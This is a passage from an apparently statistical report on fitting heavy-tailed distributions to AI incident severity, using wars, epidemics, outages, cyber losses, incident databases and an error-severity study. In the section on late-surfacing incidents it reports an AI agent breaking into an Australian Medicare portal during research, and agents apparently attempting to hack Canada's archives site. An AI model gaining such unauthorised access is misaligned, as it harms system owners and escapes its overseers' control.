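White (2013) used the assassinations of American presidents to illustrate how past rare events can mislead. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecast based on history would have been zero for the next 40 years, but assassins killed three by 1901. In 1902, a forecast based on the previous 40 years would have been about five for the twentieth century, and there was one. White doesn't offer this as proof, but it shows how much a forecast can change when it depends on a handful of events.

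### Wars

There have been far fewer wars than terrorist attacks, but the tail for wars is heavier. In their original paper, Clauset and colleagues used 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured in battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. The 70 wars in the tail gave α = 1.7 (ζ = 0.7), and the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive (p = 0.46). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measured in total battle deaths without dividing by population. A power law fitted to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths gave α = 1.53 ± 0.07 (ζ = 0.53) and passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.78).

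A sample of 51 is barely above the rule of thumb, but the estimate is still fairly precise. The standard error of ζ is proportional to ζ, so a heavier tail needs fewer observations. If the power law is right, the 95% interval for the chance that a tail war exceeds 1,000 times x_min runs from about 1 in 110 to 1 in 14. The data include wars of that size. The Second World War, with 16.6 million recorded battle deaths, was about 2,400 times x_min. Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war that large in 100 years if the risk stays constant.

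But 95 wars are too few to show whether the risk has stayed constant. Between 1823 and 1939, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average, and between 1940 and 2003, one began every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, and 62% of them included a period at least as peaceful as the one since 1940. The calm since 1940 would have to continue for about another 100 years before a conventional test could rule out chance, which Clauset attributes partly to the small sample. If a safety measure halved the rate of very severe AI incidents, the drop could also take a long time to detect.

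Other statisticians have found a change in much the same data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) modelled the sizes of all 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, including those below the tail, and found that 1950 was the most likely point of change in the distribution. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also found a change around 1950, and others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. Using every war makes a change easier to detect, but most of the additional information comes from smaller wars, so these results don't establish that the chance of the very largest wars has changed.

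Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, obtained a larger sample by going back 2,000 years and including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. They collected 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts above 25,000 casualties gave ξ = 1.50 ± 0.12, or a ζ of about 0.67. The 95% interval for ζ is about 0.57 to 0.80, entirely below 1, so the fitted mean is infinite.

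The true mean cannot be infinite, because a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the casualties Y with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the threshold and H is the world population. The transformation hardly changes ordinary values but stretches those near the ceiling towards infinity. They fit the tail to the transformed values and then convert the result back to obtain a finite mean. For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, scaled to the world population of 2015, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the corrected mean was 36.9 million. The record understates the mean because the worst conflicts that the fitted tail allows have not happened. Raising the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion people increased the corrected mean only to 40.4 million.

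This larger sample is less uniform. Historians have merged many separate campaigns into single events such as the "Mongolian Invasions", and the 13 million deaths attributed to an eighth-century rebellion in China could be ten times too many. Cirillo and Taleb found that the exponent barely changed when they varied the casualty figures between the lowest and highest estimates. They also ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly removed up to 10% of the tail, and the exponent still implied an infinite mean in more than 99% of them. For a tail this heavy, the finding that ζ is below 1 is robust even to large errors in individual events.

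Combining different kinds of event is riskier. Clauset left out civil wars because they have different causes and fewer become very large, although including them would have greatly increased the sample. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts 191 civil wars and 38 interstate wars since 1946. The civil wars killed an average of 20,858 people in battle, and the interstate wars 93,334. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, while interstate wars remain at risk of escalating further. A tail fitted to both together would mostly describe civil wars.

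Clauset, Walter and colleagues get more data from each war by tracking how its battle deaths changed from year to year. Their 299 civil conflicts provide 1,714 conflict-years and 1,415 year-to-year changes. Battle deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to shrink by the same factor. A model built from these changes reproduces the distribution of civil war sizes, while versions without escalation do not. However, 44% of the recorded changes are zero, probably because the source often divided a multi-year total evenly between the years. Forecasts for individual wars also remain extremely uncertain. Recording how AI incidents grow, for example by counting victims each day, would likewise help explain large incidents, but it might not make the estimate of their severity much more precise.

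### Epidemics, power cuts and cyber losses

In *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb claimed that the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, have a power-law tail. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted both a power law and a lognormal to the same data. The power law, starting at about 33,000 deaths, had an exponent of ζ = 0.34, which implies an infinite mean. The lognormal, starting at 1,000 deaths, fitted all 72 epidemics well (p = 0.95) and has a finite mean.

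When Corral compared the power law directly with the lognormal, the power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also kept rising with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal, and simulated lognormal data showed the same patterns as the real epidemics. We therefore cannot tell from the 72 epidemics whether the mean is infinite. But the choice of distribution matters less than it seems for the general level of danger, because even the fitted lognormal has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic.

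Records of power cuts come closer to providing enough data. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, studied six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States. They grouped power-line outages that overlapped in time into events and counted an event as large if it had at least ten outages. They found 558 large events, with ζ = 1.3. Their resilience index combines the frequency of large events with the average logarithm of their size. They calculate that about 199 large events are enough to keep the index's standard error to 10%, and this utility collects that many in just over two years. An index based on the sizes themselves would need about 1,090 events, or almost 12 years of data, because a few huge events dominate it. An insurer or regulator who wants to estimate the average loss from AI incidents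 has the same difficulty, because that average also depends on the sizes themselves.

The utility's data also show that pooling events with different causes can lead an analyst to underestimate how often very large events occur. Ahmad and Dobson estimated a ζ of 1.03 for the 280 large events caused mainly by trees, 0.50 for the 29 caused by weather, and 2.51 for the 249 with other causes. If each power law held for larger events, we would expect about five events with at least 1,000 outages in six years, more than half of them caused by weather. The pooled exponent of 1.3 implies only one or two. The pooled fit is precise because it uses 558 events, but most of them contain little information about weather, the cause that matters most for the largest events.

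The same concern applies to cyber losses, the closest of these cases to AI. Henderson and colleagues fitted a power law and extrapolated across a hundredfold increase in losses to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. Their fit makes an event 25 to 49 times less likely over that increase, which is a narrow range for such a long extrapolation. But the range is valid only if the smaller events that make up most of their data belong to the same tail as the catastrophes, and four catastrophes are too few to test that well.

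### What a wide interval can still show

Defenders of these methods do not claim that the estimates are precise. Clauset and Woodard asked whether an attack as large as the one in New York was a freak event, and would have called it one if its chance were below 1%. All their fitted tails gave at least 11%, and the lowest of the 90% intervals began at 6%. The estimates differed by a factor of three, but all implied that the attack was not a freak event. The simulations by Cui and colleagues show that such intervals can be too narrow, but the gap between 6% and 1% leaves some margin for error.

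Ahmad and Dobson make a similar case for extrapolating to blackouts larger than any on record. They accept that the uncertainty is considerable, but they think a rough estimate is better than ignoring the largest possible blackouts, which account for so much of the risk. Cui and colleagues are wary of the assumptions behind the terrorism estimates, but they value a statistical model more because it makes every assumption explicit than because it gives precise answers. A critic can then change one assumption and see how much the result changes, which is difficult with an expert's unexplained guess.

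Whether a wide interval is useful for AI depends on where it lies. With ten tail events and an estimated ζ of 1.5, the interval ranges from negligible to serious danger, so it could not help anyone decide how much capital to hold or whether to restrict a system. If the estimated ζ were 0.5 instead, the interval for the chance of exceeding 1,000 times x_min would run from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 4, and even the low end would be alarming. Under a power law, a small sample can therefore show that a tail is very dangerous more easily than it can show that one is safe. A lognormal could still make the far tail much thinner, so an analyst would need to fit both distributions, as Clauset and Woodard did, and trust the conclusion only if it holds under both.

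Shorter extrapolations are also more realistic. With 100 tail events and an estimated ζ of 1.5, the 95% interval for the chance that a tail event exceeds 50 times x_min, a little over twice the typical largest event, runs from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 110. An insurer could use an estimate that precise. Collecting 100 tail events might not take long either. AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 in the index that Trout and colleagues report, and if the total number of tail events also doubled each year, ten would become 80 in three years. However, most of those 80 would come from the last two years, and the systems involved might differ greatly from those in the first ten.

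## Whether recorded incidents represent the rest, and the future

Collecting more incidents in the same way narrows the interval around an estimated exponent, but the interval can still be centered on the wrong value. Recorded incidents may differ in severity from unrecorded ones, and future incidents may differ from past ones.

### How selective reporting changes the exponent

Incidents missing at random do not bias the exponent. A database that catches 10% of incidents at every level of severity gives a frequency ten times too low, but the same ζ as a complete one. Missing incidents can bias the exponent when the chance of being recorded depends on severity. This is likely for a database built from news reports, because a fatal crash gets more coverage than a dented bumper.

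Suppose that severity has a tail exponent of ζ, so that its density is proportional to x^(−ζ−1), and that the chance of recording an incident rises with severity as x^γ. The density of the recorded incidents is proportional to the product:

x^(−ζ−1) · x^γ = x^(−(ζ−γ)−1)

The recorded incidents therefore follow a power law too, but with a tail exponent of ζ − γ. For example, if the true ζ is 1.5 (α = 2.5) and γ is 0.5, an incident 100 times as severe is ten times as likely to be recorded, and the recorded data have a ζ of 1.0 (α = 2.0). The true mean is three times x_min, but the recorded tail appears to have an infinite mean. The estimated chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 times x_min is 1 in 1,000, while the true chance is 1 in 32,000. A goodness-of-fit test does not detect this error, because the recorded data do follow a power law.

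The probability of recording an incident cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually stop rising with severity. Suppose 1,000 tail incidents happen and a database records 10% of those at x_min, with the share growing at γ = 0.5 until it reaches 100% at 100 times x_min. The database then holds about 150 tail incidents, and the exponent fitted to them is close to 1.

| Size | True expected number | Estimate from the 150 recorded incidents |
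|---|---|---|
| At least x_min | 1,000 | 150 |
| At least 10 × x_min | 32 | 15 |
| At least 100 × x_min | 1 | 1.5 |
| At least 1,000 × x_min | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| At least 10,000 × x_min | 0.001 | 0.015 |

The analyst starts with too few incidents but overestimates the chance that each is enormous. These errors nearly cancel around the size at which the record becomes complete. Beyond that size the estimate gets steadily worse, and at 10,000 times x_min it is 15 times too high. Correcting only the number of incidents would make the overestimate worse. If the analyst learned that there had really been 1,000 incidents but kept the exponent of 1, the estimate at the largest size in the table would be 100 times too high.

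Selection can also make the tail look too thin. If companies settle their largest claims confidentially, γ is negative, and with γ = −0.5, a true ζ of 1.5 looks like 2. The value of γ for AI incidents is unknown, and even its sign may differ between car crashes, which happen in public, and frauds, which victims may be too embarrassed to report.

### A check against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare direct check on a public database, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database (AIID), which had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. From January 2019, when their comparison starts, the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California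 received up to 22 collision reports. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", once using the database and once using the state's reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, shows how the two sources can disagree. Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero in the state's records, but the risk score calculated from the database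 rose because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

The two sources disagree partly because the database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues do not consider autonomous because a human supervises the car. The comparison also uses the number of incidents per month, not their severity, so it provides no estimate of γ. The severities recorded in a database can give roughly the right exponent even if the database misses most crashes and gets their timing wrong.

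The severity ratings do not help much either. Of the 75 incidents, 72 (96%) are rated "negligible" (33) or "minor" (39), three are "substantial", and none are "severe". These low ratings do not show that the database mostly catches harmless events, since it includes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018. One of the three "substantial" incidents is a set of allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. The ratings come from a field about national security, which Abraham and colleagues conclude reflects regulatory or societal impact more than physical harm, so a tail fitted to them would not describe how badly people were hurt.

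### An exponent for news coverage

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) have already published a power-law exponent for AI incidents in *RiskNet*, but it describes how much news coverage incidents received rather than how severe they were. They used language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English or Chinese, for concrete incidents, and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The number of reports per incident had a heavy tail, with an average of 4.87 and a maximum of 151. When they plotted the probability that an incident exceeded a given number of reports, the curve looked approximately straight on log-log axes, and they fitted an exponent of about 2.53.

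They call this number α but don't say which convention they use. ζ is 1.53 if α is the density exponent and 2.53 if α is the slope of the plotted exceedance curve.

Even with the right convention, the estimated tail would describe coverage, not harm. Suppose that coverage grows with harm x as x^β. The chance that harm exceeds x is then the chance that coverage exceeds x^β, so the tail exponent ζ for harm is β times the exponent for coverage. With a coverage exponent of 1.53, harm would have a ζ of 1.53 if coverage were proportional to harm, but 0.77 if coverage grew as the square root of harm. Mean harm would be finite in the first case and infinite in the second. Coverage also tracks harm only loosely in practice, since a crash involving one pedestrian can get more attention than a fraud with thousands of victims.

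The grouping method also influences the exponent. Zhang and colleagues add a report to an incident only if their model matches it with every report already there. When they tried a looser rule that required only a chain of matches, more than 260,000 reports merged into one incident. Their program also compares each report with only the 150 most similar reports from each of two searches, which makes it harder for a group to grow very large. The far end of the tail therefore depends partly on settings they chose for good practical reasons.

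About 30% of the incidents in RiskNet have only one report, which suggests that many others received none. Some of these single-report incidents are probably fragments of larger ones, because in a test the method produced 476 groups from 351 real incidents.

### Incidents that surface late or under another name

An incident that eventually becomes public may still be missing when an analyst collects the data. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models hacked into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency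 on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the next day. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

A similar case in Canada took about four months to surface. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, reports that AI agents apparently tried and failed to hack the website of the national archives on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce told the government about the attempts on 28 September. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents.

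A public incident database downloaded at the end of August would have contained neither case. Outsiders learned of both only because somebody later looked for traces of them. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, so the Medicare breach may not be severe enough to belong in the tail, but a more harmful intrusion could stay hidden in the same way.

Reporting delays matter more when incidents are increasing quickly. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between vehicle incidents and their news reports, although half of the delays in their fitted model are shorter than about 17 days. If the number of incidents doubles every year, more than a quarter of all incidents so far happened in the last 170 days. The newest data will make the tail look too heavy if severe incidents become public sooner than minor ones, or too thin if companies take longer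 to disclose severe incidents.

Insurance claims data also undercount AI losses, because insurers file many of them under older categories. Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, reported in November 2026 that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) explains that many of the losses end up under cyber insurance, product liability or directors' and officers' liability. Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes a large "grey area" of cyber attacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably plays a role that nobody can prove.

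Allianz's explanation of the labels is plausible, although it sells insurance and has an interest in persuading businesses that their losses are larger than they appear. Labelling can be hard, as in one of its cases, where a cyber-related outage hit a retailer's supply chain platform. AI did not cause the outage, but the retailer relied on AI for forecasts and inventory, so its warehouses had to go back to paper and the loss grew. Whether this claim counts as an AI loss depends on the definition. Insurers also investigate large claims more thoroughly than small ones, so they may identify AI's role more often in large losses. That would make γ positive and the recorded tail too heavy.

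### What changes when the systems change

Even a complete record describes only the past. As AI systems become more capable and more widely used, they can cause more incidents, larger incidents, or a different mix of small and large ones.

A change of scale makes every incident larger by the same factor. For example, if a failure in a shared model harms all of its users at once, a tenfold increase in users makes the same failure ten times as harmful. Under a power law, multiplying all severities by k multiplies the number of incidents above any fixed size in the tail by k^ζ. With ζ = 1.5 and k = 10, that number rises about 32-fold. The exponent stays the same, so above a fixed x_min the data look as if incidents had become 32 times as frequent. An analyst who combined the old frequency with the unchanged exponent would miss the increase.

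The exponent, ζ, can change if people become better or worse at stopping incidents early. In a simple model, an incident grows tenfold at each step unless somebody contains it first. If defenders contain 90% of incidents at each step, a tenth of them reach the next tenfold size, so ζ is 1 and the chance of an incident growing by a factor of 1,000 is 1 in 1,000. If defenders contain 95%, ζ rises to 1.3 and the chance falls to 1 in 8,000. If they contain only 80%, ζ falls to 0.7 and the chance rises to 1 in 125.

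This example is invented, but containment does make a large difference in practice. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to the insurer's press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that gets as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim detects and contains early. AI can help both attackers and defenders, so nobody can be sure whether the exponent will rise or fall.

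### Predicting severe errors from minor ones

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether a tail fitted under one set of conditions holds under another. Wang asked each of 21 language models with publicly available weights 10,000 questions, covering eight subjects and five levels of difficulty. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confidently invented), in half-point steps.

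Wang borrowed the Gutenberg–Richter law from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors rated at least m. Each further point on the scale divides N(m) by 10^b, so a small b means a large share of the errors are severe. Before running the test, Wang predicted that a fit to errors on the two easiest levels would forecast how many errors rated 3 or more each model would make on the two hardest levels.

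The forecast was partly right about which models would make the most severe errors. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.443, statistically significant but well below the 0.75 Wang had set as the criterion for success. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only four models and was too low for the other 17.

The average slope was almost the same on easy questions (0.92) as on hard ones (0.96). Wang therefore attributes the failure to a shift in level, meaning that hard questions produce more errors at every severity. This is a problem for forecasting from past incidents, because a forecaster cannot detect such a shift in data from the easy questions. The change in slope from easy to hard questions also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Over two points of the scale, a change of that size alters the predicted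 number by a factor of about 2.7, so the slope may also have contributed to the error for some models.

A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models' ratings. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. The ratings stop at 4, so Wang makes no claim about the far tail. Earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes means a power law for energy. If each point on Wang's scale meant ten times as much harm, harm would follow a power law for the four models with exponential ratings, with ζ equal to b. The study doesn't establish that harm rises by this ratio.

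The results also depended on the lower bound. Wang compared 14 "dense" models, which use all of their parameters for every word. When Wang fitted a separate lower bound for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b). When Wang fixed the lower bound at 1.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.84, so larger models had thinner tails. Wang's interpretation is that larger models make fewer moderate errors relative to small slips, but more outright fabrications relative to other serious errors, so the two results describe different parts of the distribution. Human raters confirmed the negative correlation in a smaller sample.

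The separate lower bounds may also have created part of the trend. In Wang's full results, the two models with the heaviest tails have a lower bound of 0.5, while all six models with a lower bound of 3 are among the seven with the thinnest tails. These slopes describe different parts of the scale, so comparing them is risky. An analyst comparing the severity tails of two generations of AI systems could make the same mistake.

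*ERRORQUAKE* measures wrong answers, which may harm nobody, but it does show that severity can change without any change in frequency. Wang found 85 pairs of models with nearly the same error rate but clearly different slopes, or 31 using only the ratings by language models. If a company replaces one model with another that makes as many errors, the old severity tail may no longer apply.

### Jumps past a threshold

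Some researchers worry about a more abrupt change, in which a system behaves safely until some quantity crosses a threshold and then fails on a much larger scale. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) examines when such jumps would produce a heavy tail. The model has a randomly varying control parameter, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks. There is no loss unless the parameter passes the threshold. If it does, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss Y depends on d, how far the parameter is past the threshold.

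The outcome depends on how Y varies with d. Suppose first that the loss is largest just above the threshold and falls with distance, as Y = d^(−k). A loss greater than y then requires d to be less than y^(−1/k). For large y this is a very narrow range, and the chance of landing in it is roughly proportional to its width:

P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/k)

This is a power law with ζ = 1/k. It arises for almost any distribution of the control parameter that has some chance of falling just above the threshold. When k = 1, ζ is 1 and the mean is infinite.

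Suppose the loss grows with distance, as Y = d^k. The loss exceeds y only when d exceeds y^(1/k), so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of the control parameter. If d has a power-law tail with exponent τ, the loss has a power-law tail with exponent ζ = τ/k. If d is exponential, the loss follows a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than any power law. If d has a maximum, the loss also has a maximum.

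Perrier concludes that the tail is "asymptotically Pareto-like", but the proof mixes the two cases. It assumes that the worst losses occur closest to the threshold, then uses a formula in which they occur furthest from it. Perrier's main example, called a fold, belongs to the second case, since the new state grows with the square root of d. If the loss is the square of that state, it is proportional to d, so it follows a power law only if d already does. The first case produces heavy tails on its own, but it requires the smallest possible crossing to do the most damage, which is hard to picture in a real system.

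The model is more useful as a warning about extrapolation. If crossing the threshold causes a jump of finite size, after which every loss is at least $1 billion, then the record before the first crossing contains no losses from this mechanism, not even moderately large ones that an analyst could use to estimate the tail. Perrier recommends monitoring the control parameter and keeping it away from the threshold. That does not require a fitted tail, but it does require knowing which quantity to watch, which Perrier acknowledges is still open to debate.

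### Upper limits on harm

Real harm has a ceiling, since a failure cannot harm more people than the system can reach, and a fraud cannot take more money than the victims have or can borrow. If a power law holds up to a ceiling of H times x_min and nothing larger can happen, the mean severity, in multiples of x_min, is

mean = ζ/(1 − ζ) · (H^(1−ζ) − 1)/(1 − H^(−ζ))

for any ζ other than 1. At ζ = 1 it is approximately ln H.

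| Tail exponent ζ | Mean without a ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million × x_min | Ceiling of 1 billion × x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | infinite | 92 | 530 |
| 1 | infinite | 14 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At ζ = 1.5, an analyst can ignore a ceiling of a million times x_min. But an infinite mean in a fit is a sign that the average depends on the worst events that are physically possible. Selective reporting makes it harder to judge whether the average depends on those events. If it makes a true ζ of 1.5 look like 1, an analyst using the same ceiling would estimate a mean of 14 times x_min instead of the correct 3 times x_min.

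Even when the mean is finite, it can be far above the average of the recorded incidents. If ζ = 0.75 and the ceiling is a million times x_min, about 45% of the expected harm comes from incidents within a factor of ten of the ceiling, but only about one tail incident in 6,800 is that large. The largest of 100 recorded tail incidents would typically be around 460 times x_min. Losses up to that size average about 11 times x_min, while the true mean is 92 times x_min.

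The ceiling may also rise over time. If ten times as many people depend on one system, the largest possible failure may be ten times as large. At ζ = 0.75, that increase alone raises the mean by almost 80%, even if no incident has yet come near the old limit.

Insurers can cap what they pay by contract. Suppose a policy pays only the first 100 times x_min of each loss. At ζ = 0.75, the insurer expects to pay about 9.6 times x_min per tail incident, however high the physical limit on losses is. The cap protects the insurer from the unknown part of the tail, but the victims or the government must bear the rest of any larger loss.

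### What better reporting can repair

Other industries show that a nearly complete record is possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, and at least ten other systems supply some of those it misses. If at least 91% of the collisions above some size are recorded, selection can hardly distort the exponent estimated from them. A legal duty to report every incident above a stated loss would be especially useful, because analysts could use that loss as the lowest possible x_min and ignore the incomplete data below it.

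A mandatory register can also help correct a less complete database. Suppose a database based on news reports contains 5% of the register's minor incidents and 50% of its incidents that are 100 times as severe. The more severe incidents are ten times as likely to enter the database, so γ = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5, and the analyst can add 0.5 to the exponent fitted to the database. Any error in γ adds an equal error to the estimate of ζ. Applying the correction to another kind of incident would also require new evidence, since journalists may treat a car crash and a data breach very differently.

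Exposure data mainly improve the estimate of frequency. California recorded 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, and the AIID lists 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The rate is also imperfect because the mileage covers only California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. No regulator keeps a comparable count for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub.

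Information about how people use a system could also help estimate severity. Wang's forecasts failed because hard questions raised the number of errors at every level. An analyst who knew what share of a system's use was hard tasks, and had error data for both hard and easier tasks, could allow for such a shift. This works only for tasks people have already given the system.

Reporting rules also have limits. Companies that fear fines may report less to a voluntary system, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* suggests that regulators may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible. Companies also cannot report incidents they don't know about. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email to the agency, but it could have done little to shorten the weeks before OpenAI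 found the breach.

Good records would also let analysts check each year whether the tail has changed, though the check would not be very sensitive. Suppose ζ fell from 1.5 to 1.2 between two years with 100 recorded tail incidents each. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.19, so a conventional test would usually fail to detect the change, even though the chance that a tail incident exceeds 1,000 times x_min would have risen eightfold.

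## Whether an exponent can be borrowed from economic or other loss data

An analyst who cannot estimate a tail exponent from AI incidents could borrow one from other data, but the exponents in the data sets discussed so far range from 0.34 for epidemics to 3.4 for household consumption. One reason to choose the exponent of firm sizes, about 1, is that the tail of AI losses may come from the sizes of the companies affected. The fact that AI losses and firm sizes are both very unequal is not enough to justify the choice.

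### How harm could inherit the tail of firm sizes

Suppose a company's faulty chatbot costs each of its customers $10. The total loss is $10,000 if the company has 1,000 customers and $10 million if it has a million. If all companies are equally likely to have such a failure, the losses have the same tail exponent as the number of customers per company.

In practice the harm per customer varies too, but under certain conditions this does not change the exponent. Let S be the number of customers, with tail exponent ζ, and let H be the average harm per customer in an incident. If S and H are independent and H has a lighter tail than S, then for large x

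P(S·H > x) ≈ E[H^ζ] · P(S > x)

where E stands for the average. This result is Breiman's lemma. As *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states it, "lighter" means that the average of H raised to some power slightly above ζ is finite.

The reason is that if the harm per customer is h, the loss exceeds x when the company has more than x/h customers. Under a power law, dividing the threshold by h multiplies the chance of exceeding it by h^ζ, and averaging over all values of h gives a factor of E[H^ζ]. Suppose, for example, that ζ = 1 and that the harm is $1 per customer in nine incidents out of ten and $100 in the tenth. Large losses are then 10.9 times as likely as they would be if the harm were always $1, but each tenfold increase in size still divides their chance by ten.

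The lemma describes a limit, and the losses in a real database may be too small for it to apply. Suppose that ζ = 1, the smallest company has one customer, and H is lognormal with a median of $1 and a standard deviation of 2 for its natural logarithm. Raising the threshold from $10 to $100 divides the chance of a loss above it by only 4.8. The next two tenfold increases divide it by 7.9 and 9.7. An analyst who fitted the smaller losses would therefore estimate a heavier tail than the largest losses have.

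If the harm per customer, H, has a heavier tail than S, the loss has the same exponent as H, and firm sizes can't be used to estimate ζ.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Independence may also fail, since large companies may have better safeguards or attract more skilled attackers. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to some cases where the two quantities are dependent, but an analyst would still have to know how they depend on each other.

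A simple way to allow for dependence is to let harm grow as size^β. Harm then exceeds x when size exceeds x^(1/β), so the tail exponent becomes ζ/β. The tail gets heavier if β is above 1 and lighter if it is below 1.

Larger companies may also have more incidents. If the number of incidents at a company grows as size^γ, large companies account for a larger share of incidents than of companies, and the exponent falls by γ. The arithmetic is the same as for selective reporting, but here the higher share of large incidents is real. With both changes, the exponent is (ζ − γ)/β.

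The table applies this formula to firm sizes with ζ = 1. The rows are illustrations, not findings about AI, although the values 0.6, 0.66 and 1.3 come from studies of data breaches.

| Incidents per company | Harm per incident | Tail exponent of harm | Chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 × x_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all sizes | Proportional to size | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same for all sizes | Grows as size^0.66 | 1.52 | 1 in 35,000 |
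| Same for all sizes | Grows as size^1.3 | 0.77 | 1 in 200 |
| Grow as size^0.6 | Proportional to size | 0.40 | 1 in 16 |
| Grow as size^0.6 | Grows as size^0.66 | 0.61 | 1 in 66 |
| Proportional to size | Proportional to size | 0 | Depends on the largest company |

The last row may be the most natural assumption, since a company with ten times as many users gives its AI system ten times as many chances to fail. Its exponent of 0 means that each tenfold range of company sizes has equally many incidents, so the tail can't be calculated without an upper limit on company size. If companies had between 1,000 and 1 billion users, the average incident would occur at a company with about 72 million users. If the largest had 100 million, the average would be about 8.7 million. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the largest provider rather than on the borrowed exponent.

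For a flaw in a shared AI model, the relevant size is the developer's share of deployments. Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for more than 80% of deployments. An exponent estimated from millions of firms describes so few developers poorly. Also, not every flaw would reach all of a developer's customers, because developers maintain several model families and most companies that build on them keep a rival's model as a backup.

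Even for failures at individual companies, firm size may be the wrong quantity to take an exponent from. Trout and colleagues call headcount and revenue crude measures of exposure. A large firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI is much less exposed than a small one that runs many autonomous customer-service agents. The tail of the harm distribution would more plausibly follow that of AI use, which could have a different exponent from firm size.

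### A trial on data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008) tested the inheritance argument on a related kind of loss in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, using 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 stolen records, the number of records per breach followed a power law with ζ = 0.7 ± 0.1. Among 374 universities and listed companies, the largest losses grew as size^1.3, with size measured in people. Taking ζ = 1 for the sizes of organisations, they derived an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which agrees with the observed value.

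The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence. The calculation treats organisations of all sizes as equally likely to suffer a breach. It also applies the exponent for firm sizes to every kind of organisation, although only 35% of the breaches were at businesses.

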